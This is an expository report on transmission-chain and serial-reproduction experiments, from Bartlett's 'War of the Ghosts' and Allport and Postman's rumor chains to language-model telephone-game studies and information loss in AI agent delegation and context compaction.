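# Serial reproduction and transmission-chain experiments with humans and language models

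## What transmission-chain experiments are and what they measure

In a transmission-chain experiment, participants pass material such as a story, a drawing or a set of instructions along a line. Each participant receives only the version that the previous one produced and uses it to make a version for the next. Psychologists have used the method since Frederic Bartlett described it in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In the last few years, researchers have also run these experiments with language models as the participants.

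The children's game of telephone has the same structure. One child whispers a sentence to a second, who whispers what she heard to a third, and so on until the last child says aloud what they heard. The game shows that messages change, but it is hard to learn much more from it because the players make up a new sentence each round, nobody records the versions in between, and a bad result may be due to one child who mumbled.

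An experimenter starts with a fixed source text so that every later version can be compared with it. Participants are isolated from one another, so the fourth cannot ask the first what she meant. The experimenter runs several chains from the same source because a detail may disappear from one chain in twenty by accident, but probably not from eighteen. A scoring scheme then converts each version into numbers. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes a typical design with four parallel chains of four people.

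Language models make much larger designs practical. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on three writing tasks, starting from 20 human-written texts. It ran each combination five times for 50 hops, where a hop is one step from a transmitter to the next, producing 1,800 chains and 90,000 rewritings. With models, experimenters can also keep the instruction the same at every link, as *Lost Before Translation* (2026) did, so any pattern must come from repeating one operation and not from differences between participants.

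Adding hops to a chain does not add evidence in proportion, though, because the versions are not independent observations. An error at hop two is usually still there at hop nine. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which ran 15-hop chains from 20 texts, accounted for this by giving each chain its own baseline in the statistical model.

### Serial reproduction, repeated reproduction and iterated learning

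Serial reproduction is Bartlett's version of the transmission chain. Each person studies the material and reproduces it, usually from memory, and the reproduction becomes the next person's source. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), the reprinted chapter on the method, Bartlett wrote that its purpose was to study the combined effect of the changes many people make to material such as rumors and folk tales.

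In repeated reproduction, one person recalls the same material several times. An earlier chapter, also titled *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), describes the procedure. The first attempt usually comes after 15 minutes, and later ones follow at increasing intervals. This shows how one person's memory changes over time, which a chain of different people cannot show. Bartlett noticed that frequent recall soon fixes the material in one form, while long gaps let it keep changing almost indefinitely. Recall fell across Bartlett's tests but improved in some others, a contradiction that Wheeler and Roediger's *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* later traced mainly to the interval between tests.

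One person's repeated retellings can't substitute for a chain of people. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared the two methods directly, using word lists that tempt people to recall a related word that was never on the list. Recall of the real words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list several times (repeated reproduction), but fell markedly when each person studied the previous person's recall (serial reproduction). Recall of the false words held steady along the chain, so they made up a growing share of what people passed on. This is probably because someone recalling a list for the fourth time has studied the original list, whereas the fourth person in a chain has seen only the third person's version.

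So access to the source seems to matter more than the number of participants. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish describe a design in which a participant's answer on one trial generates the material for the next, which may go to the same participant or to another. Experiments with language models often use one model for every link, and these are still full transmission chains if each call receives only the previous output.

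In iterated learning, each learner infers a rule, a category or a language from examples that the previous learner produced, and then produces examples for the next. *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) defines it as acquiring a behavior by observing others who acquired it in the same way. Because learners have to generalize beyond the examples they see, the method can show order emerging from a source that had none, which retelling studies cannot. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) reviews an experiment in which participants learned made-up labels for colored moving shapes. The first labels were random. Each participant saw only some of the pictures with their labels but had to name all of them, and those names trained the next participant. By the tenth participant in one chain, the original labels had given way to a more systematic set, in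 which each label had a beginning for the color, a middle for the shape and an ending for the motion.

### Loss, error and drift

A detail that doesn't arrive intact may have dropped out. It may also have changed through random error, so that a report of 47 visitors becomes 41 in one chain and 74 in another. Or it may have drifted, changing in a consistent direction over several hops, as when chain after chain turns 47 into "about 50" and then "more than 50".

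Most chain experiments give each person a single attempt, so some of the change they measure comes from inexperience rather than from transmission itself. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes* had participants practice a sequence of notes until they had played it correctly ten times in a row, and still found change from one generation to the next.

Drift toward an attractor, a form that chains approach from many different starting points, is easy to confuse with decay, the loss of content. Suppose an experimenter starts twenty chains from one long, odd story, and all twenty end short and ordinary. The odd details may simply have worn away, or short, ordinary stories may be an attractor. Twenty more chains from the same story would not settle the question. Chains that start from different stories might, because decay can only remove content, while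 an attractor will also pull a chain toward content it did not have.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated learning*, ran this kind of test with 288 students. The students learned how the length of one bar on a screen predicted the height of another, and their answers on a later test became the training examples for the next student. Eight chains of nine students started from each of four relationships: a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve, and a random pairing. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended on the rising line. The random pairing contained no line, so the learners must have supplied it from their prior, meaning what they expected before they saw any data. The other four chains were on a falling line when the experiment stopped, and it is unknown whether they would have switched to the rising line. If the experiment had used only the rising line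 as a starting point, it would have shown nearly perfect copying, and the experimenters might have concluded that people transmit such relationships faithfully.

Perez and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. They plotted a property of the final text, such as its length, against the same property of the starting text, and fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × starting value

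where *I* is the intercept and *s* the slope. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at *I* / (1 − *s*), which they call the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − *s*. To take invented numbers, let texts of 100 words end at 60 words and texts of 20 words end at 44. The slope is then 0.2 and the intercept 40, which puts the attractor at 50 words with a strength of 0.8. Long texts shrink toward 50 and short ones grow toward it. Plain proportional loss fits the same equation with an intercept of zero, and its "attractor" is an empty page.

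### Measures

In this report, fidelity is the share of the original content that is still present and correct at a given hop. To measure it, a researcher breaks the source into content units, usually single facts or statements, and checks each version for every unit. This coding is routine enough that Stubbersfield sets it as a student exercise in *Exercise 4 Instructions*.

A single percentage does not distinguish a missing fact from a false one, which can be much worse for anyone who has to act on the message. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had AI models write short notes about small artificial worlds whose 323 rules were known in advance, and paired each rule with a multiple-choice question. One option was always that the note did not contain the answer. A reader who had only the note answered the questions, and the answers showed whether each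 rule was right, wrong or absent.

The half-life is the number of hops after which half of the content remains. If each unit survives a hop with probability *p*, the half-life is ln(0.5) / ln(*p*), so 95% survival per hop gives about 13.5 hops. A single half-life describes the whole chain only when all units are about equally likely to survive a hop, which is often not the case.

Similarity to the source is easier to measure, because software can compute it. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close two lists are. *The PIMMUR Principles* scored its chains this way. Such scores are useful for comparing thousands of long texts, but they are poor at detecting changes to small words. Removing "not" or "probably" from a paragraph can leave the score almost unchanged.

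Spread between chains is the distance between parallel chains at the same hop. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, measured it as the difference in meaning between pairs of stories from the same prompt, and found that all-AI chains produced more similar stories than all-human chains did. Spread is most informative alongside fidelity. If fidelity falls while the chains scatter, random error is the likely cause. But if chains from different starting points grow more alike as fidelity falls, and the texts haven't just lost nearly all their content, they are probably converging on an attractor.

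### Two curves

Suppose a message has ten details. In one kind of chain, each detail has a 0.95 probability of surviving each hop, so an average of 10 × 0.95ⁿ details remain after *n* hops. In another kind, four details always survive and the other six have a half-life of one hop, so an average of 4 + 6 × 0.5ⁿ remain.

| Hops | Steady loss | Early loss, then a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
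| 1 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

After six hops the steady chain retains many more details than the plateau chain, but it keeps losing them, and at around hop eighteen it falls below the plateau chain, which by then has lost almost nothing for a dozen hops. Measuring either chain at only one hop would be misleading. For example, someone who saw 70% of the details survive the plateau chain's first hop and assumed that rate would hold would predict 1.2 details at hop six, when 4.1 actually remain.

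When loss is steady, more details survive if the chain has fewer hops or more careful ones. Cutting the chain from twenty hops to six doubles the number of details that arrive, and raising survival per hop to 0.99 leaves 9.4 details after six hops. Re-grounding, which means showing a later link the original again, also works well against steady loss. Re-grounding every six hops keeps the average from falling below 7.4 details.

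These measures do little for the plateau chain. Shortening it from twenty hops to six preserves only a tenth of a detail more, and re-grounding at hop six restores all ten details, but three are lost again at the next hop. A better approach is to identify the six fragile details and protect them before the first hop, by rewording them or attaching them in a form that nobody is supposed to paraphrase.

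### Why a restated instruction forms a chain

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, summarize documents and write code. It can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the limited amount it can take in at once. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches files or runs a program, takes in the result, and chooses the next step until it finishes the task.

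On larger jobs, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and writes instructions for other agents, its subagents. Suppose a user writes that a web page is slow, that the database is probably to blame, and that nobody should delete anything without asking. The orchestrator tells a subagent to fix the slow database and delete nothing without asking. The subagent hands part of the job to another agent and tells it to fix the slow database. The orchestrator left out "probably", which was a hedge (a word or phrase that marks uncertainty or limits a claim), and the subagent left out the rule about deleting. The last agent can't notice either omission if it never received the user's message. A series of agents or managers who each restate a task for the next is called a delegation chain.

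A single agent can form a chain with itself through context compaction. When its history outgrows the context window, software replaces the earlier part with a summary so the agent can keep working. Liu notes that in a common design, the agent writes each summary from the previous one and the events since then. In Liu's tests of six models, handing the full record to a fresh agent did no damage, and compressing repeatedly did more damage than compressing once.

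Delegation differs from the laboratory chain in ways that affect scoring. Bartlett's participants were trying to reproduce everything they had received. An orchestrator should leave out whatever is irrelevant to a particular subagent, so a missing detail may be good editing, and a fair measure of fidelity would count only what the receiver needs. Agents may also have access to the original, if someone has arranged it. In Li and colleagues' writing chains, every contributor received the original prompt along with the previous contributor's output.

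## Bartlett's story-retelling experiments and their replications

Frederic Bartlett began his experiments at Cambridge in 1913, almost twenty years before he published *Remembering*. Wagoner notes in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015) that Bartlett's 1917 dissertation presented them as a study of conventionalization, the process in which a group gradually works a foreign story or design into a familiar pattern. Memory was not yet their main subject. Bartlett later wrote that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave him the idea for serial reproduction by asking whether he could do something with "Russian Scandal", a parlor game much like telephone.

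Bartlett took most of his material from anthropology books because he wanted his participants to find it strange. The best-known piece, "The War of the Ghosts", is a Native American folk tale. Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe ask them to join a raid. One of them goes. During the fight he hears that he has been shot, though he doesn't feel sick, and he concludes that the warriors are ghosts. He goes home, tells everyone what happened, and dies at sunrise. For comparison, Bartlett used more familiar material, such as a report of a cricket match, passages from Emerson's essay "Self-Reliance" and a drawing of a house.

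LibreTexts' *Sir Frederick Bartlett's studies* describes the procedure for repeated reproduction. Students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents read the story twice at normal speed, and about 15 minutes later wrote down what they could remember. In serial reproduction, the written version went to another person. Participants worked alone on paper, which Bartlett admitted was very different from telling a story to listeners. He thought the setting probably made people more careful than in daily life, but he was certain that it encouraged them to shorten what they had read.

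Bartlett printed whole series of reproductions that he found illustrative and discussed the changes from one version to the next, without using statistical tests. He did some counting in related experiments. In one, 20 people looked at pictures of five military men for ten seconds each and then answered questions about them, and 60% were wrong about which way a face was looking. Wagoner defends Bartlett's approach on the ground that psychologists only settled on today's narrower definition of an experiment in the 1960s. That is fair to Bartlett, but anyone who wants to use his results still has the problem that a hand-picked series shows that a certain change can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

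### "The War of the Ghosts", retold

DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* page reprints part of a version that one of Bartlett's participants wrote after 20 hours. It comes from the repeated reproduction experiments, so the story had passed through only one person's memory, but it already differs a good deal from the original.

In the original, one young man seems to make both excuses. He says he has no arrows, and when the warriors tell him there are arrows in the canoe, he says that he might be killed and that his relatives don't know where he is. In the retelling, one man refuses "on the ground of family ties", and the other, who is willing to go, asks about arrows. This is tidier, since the man going to the fight is the one who needs them. The canoe has become a boat. The original fight, in which "many were killed", has become "some sharp fighting", a phrase that could have come from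 a British newspaper.

The largest change is that the ghosts become the enemy. In the original, they are the warriors who took the young man along, and he realizes this when he hears that he has been hit but feels fine. In the retelling, "some one was injured" and a cry goes up "that the enemy were ghosts". A war against ghosts is easier to follow than one fought alongside them. But the participant also leaves out the young man's wound, so his death at dawn no longer has a cause. Something black still comes out of his mouth, without explanation.

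A French pair who read the story a century later reduced the refusal much further. Mercier and Kalampalikis (2019), in *Repeated reproduction*, had friends recall the story together and recorded their conversations. After 15 minutes, this pair wrote the young man's reasons for staying behind as "One of the two children renounces." They had discussed the reasons at some length first. One partner thought he had to go home to see his mother, and the other corrected this to his family, then decided that he had people who counted on him. They wrote none of this down, so the next person in a chain would have received a refusal without a reason, even though the pair remembered that there was one and had partly reconstructed it.

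Bartlett reported similar changes across his material. Stories got shorter and lost their style and rhythm, and people reworked events until they seemed more familiar. People most often left out titles, proper names and specific numbers, as did the French pairs. Bartlett used the term rationalization for cases where a person adds or alters something so that puzzling events make sense, as when the man who needs arrows becomes the man who asks for them. Arguments were preserved no better than stories and tended to become, in Bartlett's words, "a bald expression of conventional opinion". Researchers who studied rumors later used the terms leveling, sharpening and assimilation for much the same changes.

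### Schemas

Bartlett explained these changes with the schema, an active organization of a person's past reactions and experience. On his account, someone who reads a story keeps a general impression of it and a few details that stood out. When they recall it later, they build a version that fits the impression, using the schema to fill in what is missing. Someone who has read many battle stories, for example, can use their knowledge of how battles usually go to reconstruct a fight they have mostly forgotten. Later researchers turned the idea into a probability calculation in which the reader's expectations are the prior.

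Some of Bartlett's other experiments suggest that this begins before people have had time to forget. He showed people pictures for between a fifteenth and a quarter of a second and asked what they had seen. One picture had a nearly illegible sign beside a gate. 80% of participants read it as a warning to trespassers, and others read it as "No road" or "keep off the grass". When shown an ambiguous shape, one person called it a pick-axe and drew it with pointed prongs, while another called it a turf-cutter and drew it with a rounded blade. Wagoner reports that Bartlett used the term "effort after meaning" for this general habit of connecting what is in front of us to something we already know.

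If the same process acts at each retelling, people with a shared background should change a story in roughly the same direction, and people from another background should change it in a different one. Bartlett expected this, writing in *Experiments on Remembering* that the finished product varies from group to group, so material with a common origin can end up in very different forms. But nearly all his participants were from one place, so his chains could not test whether people from different backgrounds change a story differently.

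### Replications of repeated reproduction

For decades, researchers tried and failed to replicate Bartlett's results on individual memory, and some concluded that it couldn't be done. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure more closely. Participants read "The War of the Ghosts" and recalled it after 15 minutes and again after a week. Those the researchers could still reach recalled it once more after six months. Over time, participants forgot more of the story and distorted a growing proportion of the material. At the long delays, they also added statements that weren't in the original. The pattern Bartlett described does seem to be real, at least for this story.

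Mercier and Kalampalikis ran the French version with 18 pairs of students, who recalled the story after 15 minutes and after a week. They divided the story into 42 propositions, or units of meaning, and scored each as accurate, distorted or forgotten. They compared their results with those of Wagoner and Gillespie, who had tested pairs in 2014.

| Share of the story | Wagoner and Gillespie, 15 minutes | Wagoner and Gillespie, one week | Mercier and Kalampalikis, 15 minutes | Mercier and Kalampalikis, one week |
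|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Distorted | 41% | 41% | 41% | 49% |
| Missing | 44% | 49% | 39% | 39% |

In the 2014 study, the main effect of the extra week was that people recalled less of the story. The pairs in the French study wrote down just as much of the story the second time, but they distorted more of it. Mercier and Kalampalikis describe their result as partly a loss of material, but their averages don't show a loss.

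The 12% accuracy figure is low partly because many of the distortions it counts are harmless rewording. Mercier and Kalampalikis separated minor distortions, which change only the wording, from major ones, which change the meaning. Only 10% of the propositions that the pairs recalled after 15 minutes had a major distortion, and 11% after a week. The pairs recalled 61% of the story both times, so roughly 55% of the story was present and correct in meaning at the first session and 54% at the second. However, the share that kept its wording fell by two fifths over the week.

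The details that people got wrong also fit Bartlett's account. Participants often forgot that the weather was foggy and calm, which Mercier and Kalampalikis suggest is because people expect a storm in a tragedy. The opening at night and the death at sunrise were the two most distorted propositions, perhaps because people associate night with disaster and morning with a happy ending. But these explanations came after the results, and it would be easy to think of an equally good one if participants had remembered the fog and forgotten something else.

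The same pairs also recalled a proverb from Ivory Coast that you can have the moon on your stomach only if you accept the sun on your back, meaning roughly that comfort comes to those who put up with hardship. Ten pairs read it silently, and eight also read it aloud. Reading aloud didn't help, although the researchers had expected it to. At the first recall, after the pairs had filled in a form about themselves, 68% of the recalled propositions were distorted in the reading-aloud group and 30% in the silent group. After a week the figures were 81% and 65%. The proverb has only two propositions, so each percentage is based on about twenty recalled propositions or fewer. Still, the pairs' conversations suggest that effort after meaning made recall more accurate in this case. Pairs who had read the proverb aloud kept repeating phrases until they sounded right, while those who reproduced it correctly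 had worked out what the metaphor meant by connecting it to one they already knew.

These studies all follow the same people over time. In *Bartlett revisited*, recall of the studied words held steady when one person recalled them repeatedly and fell only along the chains. The researchers also scored accuracy as the share of written words that were correct, which doesn't penalize omissions. By the last recall, the chains were less accurate on this measure too. The final list in a chain was therefore shorter, and the words still on it were less likely to be correct. A word list has no plot to hold it together, so the size of the effect may be different for stories.

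### What Bartlett claimed about accuracy

Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory supports the general claim that memory is inherently unreliable, although psychology textbooks often credit him with showing this. A schema can preserve material as well as change it. New material should change little if a person already has a well-developed schema for that kind of material. Material that is strange but can be made familiar should change the most. Details too odd to absorb may survive as they are, and Bartlett found that people who copied pictures tended to keep trivial, disconnected details.

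This is a reasonable reading of the theory, but it makes the theory hard to test, because researchers can say that the schema absorbed any odd detail that changed and could not absorb any that survived. They could not use the theory to predict that the canoe will become a boat while the black thing from the dying man's mouth stays.

Ost and Costall also collect cases of accurate recall from Bartlett's own book. One woman remembered two proper names from "The War of the Ghosts" about ten years after reading it, even though names were among the first things most people forgot. A Swazi herdsman could rapidly recall exact details of cattle sales, which Bartlett attributed to the herdsman's and his society's strong interest in cattle. These cases are good evidence that Bartlett thought accurate memory was possible, but because they are anecdotes, they are much weaker evidence of how common it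 is. In another example, a witness in a Swaziland court recounts her whole day before explaining how she was hit on the head, and ends by saying that she died. Ost and Costall see no reason to doubt the other details, but the length of her account doesn't establish its accuracy.

The cricket report is a problem for their argument. Most of the people who passed it on had been to public schools, followed sport closely and knew the terms, so they presumably had an excellent schema for it. Bartlett thought such material should have come through accurately, but he found that "almost every possible error" had occurred. The scores and names may simply be difficult to remember, however well someone knows the game, because a schema can supply what usually happens in a match but not details that vary, such as how many runs a particular batsman made.

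Ost and Costall largely blame Bartlett for the textbook version of his work. The main text of *Remembering* is full of qualifications and exceptions, but his summaries are often more sweeping. They think he may have been tempted to overstate his case because he had become Cambridge's first professor of psychology in 1931 and still had a reputation to establish. Later writers relied mostly on the summaries, so the largest change came when Bartlett restated his own work, and the story remained stable after that. Ost and Costall present this, with some amusement, as a case of serial reproduction.

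It is a neat example, but their evidence for it is a selection of quotations, and at least one doesn't quite fit. They cite a summary in which Bartlett calls remembering "hardly ever really exact" as a categorical claim that memory is always subject to distortion, but "hardly ever" allows exceptions. One of the textbook entries they object to reports that Bartlett thought memory was "hardly ever exact", which is nearly his own phrase and keeps the hedge. Many of the other textbooks may have gone wrong less by dropping a qualifier than by treating "inexact" as if it meant "unreliable". The French results show how much the two can differ, since the pairs reproduced little of the story's wording but kept the meaning of about nine tenths of what they recalled.

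Bartlett's data fit this more moderate position fairly well. In one experiment, participants learned 80 signs that stood for words, then wrote them at speed while Bartlett dictated a story. He chose this task because it left people no time to be careful. Of 920 signs, 466 were significantly changed, so about half were reproduced more or less as learned, despite the time pressure. In an unpublished 1968 paper quoted by Ost and Costall, Bartlett said he had never meant that literal recall was impossible, only that it needed "special constricting conditions".

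### The Vanishing Hitchhiker

If schemas preserve familiar material, a story that has already survived many retellings should change less when retold than a strange one. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* (2022) tested this with the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a legend dating from at least the 1870s. In the story, a doctor gives a young woman a lift home, finds the back seat empty when he arrives, and learns from her father that she died almost two years earlier at the place where he picked her up.

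Eighty students formed 16 chains of five, and each student read and rewrote both this story and "The War of the Ghosts". Students in half of the chains had to imagine giving a statement to a policeman, keep to the exact words where they could, and leave a blank instead of guessing. The other students imagined telling a friend and did not have to worry about being exact.

Averaged over the five reproductions, students kept 24.3% of the details of the Hitchhiker and 21.2% of those of "The War of the Ghosts", a small difference. The two stories did not differ significantly in how many of their broader themes survived. The audience had a larger effect, with strict chains keeping 25.5% of the details and lenient chains 20.1%, although their retellings were about the same length. Strict chains also kept more of the themes, 63.7% against 55.1%.

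The Hitchhiker's advantage appeared only in the strict chains. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* suggests this is because people can respond to a demand for accuracy only when they have something accurate to report. That is plausible, but the experiment used only one story of each kind, and the Hitchhiker's more conventional language and clearer structure could also have helped. The strict instructions also combined an imagined policeman with explicit orders not to guess, so the benefit may have come mostly from the orders rather than the audience.

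Even with those instructions at every step, the strict chains had lost their advantage in details by the fourth reproduction. The two stories also declined at similar rates. This fits Bartlett's account poorly, because a chain that makes foreign material familiar should change the foreign story faster. The scoring may have hidden some of the difference. It gave points for surviving details but deducted none for invented ones, so inventions could make a story much more ordinary without lowering its score.

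## What rumor chains drop, stress and reshape

During the Second World War, the Harvard psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used chains much like Bartlett's to study rumors, which had become a national worry in the United States after the attack on Pearl Harbor. They described the work in a 1945 article, which Schramm (1960) reprints in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, and a book followed in 1947. In February 1942 they asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report said, and 68% thought so. President Roosevelt then denied the rumors in a radio speech. Two days later, in a similar group, about 44% of the students who knew of the speech still believed the losses were greater.

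Wartime rumors could change enormously. After a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, people in New England told one another that an American ship had been torpedoed with thousands of nurses aboard. Such a story is very hard to trace from person to person, so Allport and Postman created small rumors to study.

Six or seven volunteers waited in a side room while the experimenter projected a picture, usually a dramatic scene full of related details. One volunteer came in and stood where he could not see the screen. Someone described the picture to him, mentioning about twenty details. He then repeated as much as he could, as accurately as possible, to the next volunteer, who did the same for the one after. The picture stayed on the screen so that an audience could compare it with each version, but no volunteer saw it before speaking. More than forty groups took part, including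 students, Army trainees, hospital patients, police officials and schoolchildren.

### Leveling and sharpening

Allport and Postman called the loss of detail leveling. Averaged over 11 experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six tellings, which would leave six of the original twenty. The loss was steepest at the start. They gave the figures for each telling only in a graph, but its scale for details retained stops at 70%, so the first telling alone seems to have removed about 30% or more. A constant rate of loss with the same end point would have removed only 18% to 21% of the remaining details at each telling. The chains therefore look more like early loss followed by a plateau, and the last two versions in a chain were always the most alike.

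Allport and Postman thought the plateau came from brevity. A short statement is easy to repeat and leaves little to select from, and after a while people just recite it. Another possible explanation is that the surviving details were easier to retain from the start. The article has some support for this too, since details that interested the participants or fitted their expectations were the last to go. An easily lost detail sent on its own in a short message could help separate the two explanations. It should survive if brevity protects a message, and disappear if the kind of detail matters more.

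Sharpening means that people notice, remember and report only some of the details, which then dominate the account. In one series, every participant passed on that a boy was stealing and a man was "remonstrating with him". The unusual verb survived even though many details that mattered more were lost.

Allport and Postman called sharpening the reciprocal of leveling. The two are linked because when a description shrinks from twenty details to six, each surviving detail goes from a twentieth of the report to a sixth. The next listener will probably think that detail is more important, even if no speaker stressed it.

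But Allport and Postman also used "sharpening" for changes that leveling cannot produce. One large figure in a picture became four, and a subway train standing at a station started to move. One participant received such a garbled description of the subway scene that he decided there must have been "an accident", and the people after him accepted this and made more of it. Allport and Postman rejected the popular idea that rumors grow like snowballs, and saw no need for a category of "elaboration" because, they said, almost all exaggeration sharpened something already in the picture. That may be true of the moving train, but the accident looks a lot like elaboration.

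### Assimilation

In assimilation, people change a message they hear to fit their own habits, interests and feelings. One picture showed a Red Cross truck carrying explosives, but participants usually reported medical supplies, as they would expect of such a truck. In the retellings, a drugstore in the middle of a block moved to the corner, and kilometers on a signpost became miles. Participants' interests also affected their stories. Some groups of women, but no groups of men, turned a picture that happened to include dresses into a story entirely about dresses. When police officers formed the chain, they centered their story on the policeman and took his side.

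On this account, assimilation also affects which details people drop and which they sharpen, so Allport and Postman treated all three as parts of one process. The best evidence that the changes share a direction is that people added a chaplain, more deaths and more ruined buildings to a battle scene, but not unrelated things such as a baseball player or an apple pie. Random errors should have made the scene less like a battle in at least a few cases.

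Most of this evidence, like Bartlett's, consists of examples. The article rarely gives counts, though it does give a rough one for its most famous result.

### The razor

One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man on the subway. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the Black man held the razor in the final report, and in several he was brandishing it or threatening the white man.

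Allport and Postman did not claim to know why. They thought hatred or fear might explain some cases, but that a person with no ill will could also repeat a stereotype common at the time. Black participants changed the descriptions differently and almost always left out race. One who had heard about a Black man in a zoot suit reported a man in a zoot suit who was "possibly" Black.

"More than half" is a share of chains, and only one person in a chain needs to move the razor. Suppose that each of six people has an 11% chance of moving it to the wrong hand and that nobody moves it back. About half of all chains will then end with the razor in the wrong hand. The result could therefore come from a fairly small bias in each person, or from a large bias in the first speaker and none in the others. Only a count at each step could distinguish the two.

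The people who moved the razor had only heard a description of the picture, most of them from someone who had not seen it either. Yet later authors widely cited the study as evidence that racial stereotypes can cause eyewitnesses to make dramatic errors about an event, as Treadway and McCloskey explained in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989). Their earlier article, *Cite unseen* (1987), examined distortions of the study in the literature on eyewitness testimony.

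Some textbook versions are less wrong than that. *Spreading Rumors*, a caption in a Macmillan social psychology textbook, mentions the retellings but describes the result as a change in "people's memories", in which the man with the razor was eventually "remembered as Black". Without the words "more than half", a reader would assume that this happened every time.

In *Rumours greatly exaggerated*, Boon and Davies (1987) ran a version of the experiment that many people wrongly thought had already been done. They showed 107 students slides of a knifing on the London Underground. Half of the students saw two white men, and half saw a Black man and a white man, but a white man always held the knife. After 45 minutes, the students wrote an account and also chose between the original slide and one that gave the knife to the wrong man. Those who had seen a Black man and a white man made more errors,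 but only when they chose between the slides before writing their account. A stereotype can apparently mislead people who saw the event themselves, though the effect was much more limited than misquotations of the earlier study suggest.

### Rumors outside the laboratory

Allport and Postman acknowledged that their experiments differed from everyday rumor in five ways. In the laboratory, an audience was watching, the experimenters told participants to be accurate, listeners could not ask questions, people repeated the story almost immediately, and nobody had a personal stake in it. They argued that every difference except the lack of questions should have made the laboratory versions more accurate than ordinary rumors.

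The effect of the audience doesn't fit this argument well. In Allport and Postman's experiments, people tested with only the experimenter present gave about twice as many details as those tested in front of an audience. Caution in front of the audience may have prevented some false statements, but it evidently also led people to leave out many true details, so a 70% loss of details is probably too high an estimate for ordinary conversation.

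A personal stake may not make people less accurate, either. In *Rumors in War*, Caplow (1947) studied informal reports among American soldiers in the South Pacific. According to the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, Caplow found that many of these reports became more accurate as they spread. Men in danger tried to check what they heard, dropped details that officials denied, and stopped listening to people who had proved unreliable. A soldier could also hear the same report more than once, which gave him another chance to correct it. Soldiers still tended to get numbers wrong, as Bartlett's participants had.

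Allport and Postman had already allowed for cases like this. They accepted that a report could stay accurate if people could check it against something secure, such as a morning newspaper, but they doubted that such a report should count as a rumor. They proposed to define a rumor as a belief that people pass on without secure standards of evidence. Excluding checkable reports makes their position hard to refute, and makes it much easier to conclude, as they did, that a rumor is "never under any circumstances a valid guide" to belief or conduct. The findings from Caplow's soldiers and the laboratory chains are less contradictory than they look, because the soldiers could compare a report with other sources, while the volunteers had one speaker, whom they could not question.

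Shibutani compared many case studies and concluded that people judge reports critically when they are mildly excited, but when they are intensely excited they will act on almost anything that fits the general mood. A week after severe floods in 1955, the people of Port Jervis, New York, fled the town because of a rumor that a dam was about to break.

Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumor in a girls' school. The principal took four students out of class without explanation, and the rumor linked them to some missing examinations. The researchers found no distortion, and contrasted this with what serial reproduction studies had led people to expect. But the rumor was a single short claim, and Allport and Postman had said that a short statement would probably be passed on accurately, so this result does not contradict theirs.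 A rumor with twenty details would have been a stronger test.

The girls also made up new rumors, and did so far more when the matter was important to them. Shibutani describes a similar case, Peterson and Gist's study of the talk that followed the murder of a 15-year-old babysitter. People suspected her employer, and soon told further stories about his marriage, his absence from a party at the time of the crime, and facts the police were supposedly hiding. De Fleur (1962), in *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor*, called this pattern compounding and found it more typical of spontaneous rumors in the field. De Fleur kept Allport and Postman's term, embedding, for the leveling, sharpening and assimilation common in laboratory chains.

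Whether rumors shrink or grow depends partly on what a researcher counts. A story may get shorter each time someone repeats it, while the number of stories about the same event increases. A laboratory chain has only one story, and participants told to report what they heard are unlikely to add another.

### Campbell's list of biases

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a fuller list of such changes in a 1958 paper on systematic error by human links in communication systems. The encyclopedia biography *Campbell, Donald Thomas* traces the paper to information theory, the mathematical study of how much of a signal gets through an imperfect channel. Campbell was interested in errors that many people make in the same direction, rather than the random noise that engineers often assume.

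Such errors are harder to notice than noise. The essay *Humans, Bias, and Communication Phenomena* points out that errors from pure noise would strike a later listener as bizarre, and enough of them would make the message unintelligible. A Red Cross truck full of medical supplies sounds plausible, so the listener has no reason to suspect an error.

Campbell's list includes shortening, loss of the middle of a message, and assimilation to the message a person expects, to their own attitudes, and to the next listener's views. Researchers have tested some of these effects better than others.

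Of the changes attributed to rumor chains, shortening has the most support, at least when people retell a long message. Shibutani says that several researchers repeated Allport and Postman's experiments and found that the reports became shorter and less accurate.

Individuals usually recall the beginning and end of a list best, which is good evidence for the loss of the middle. The rumor chains are weaker evidence. Opening labels such as "This is a battle scene" tended to last through a whole series, and Allport and Postman attributed this partly to their position. But listeners can also use such a label to understand everything after it, so they might keep it wherever it came. An experimenter could test the effect of position by putting the same detail at the beginning of some messages and in the middle of others.

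Other experiments have tested assimilation to the expected message much more strictly. In one by Kalish and colleagues, learners turned random pairings into a straight line. Xu and Griffiths examined how memory biases affect serial reproduction in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, and noted that Bartlett's stories and pictures were relatively uncontrolled.

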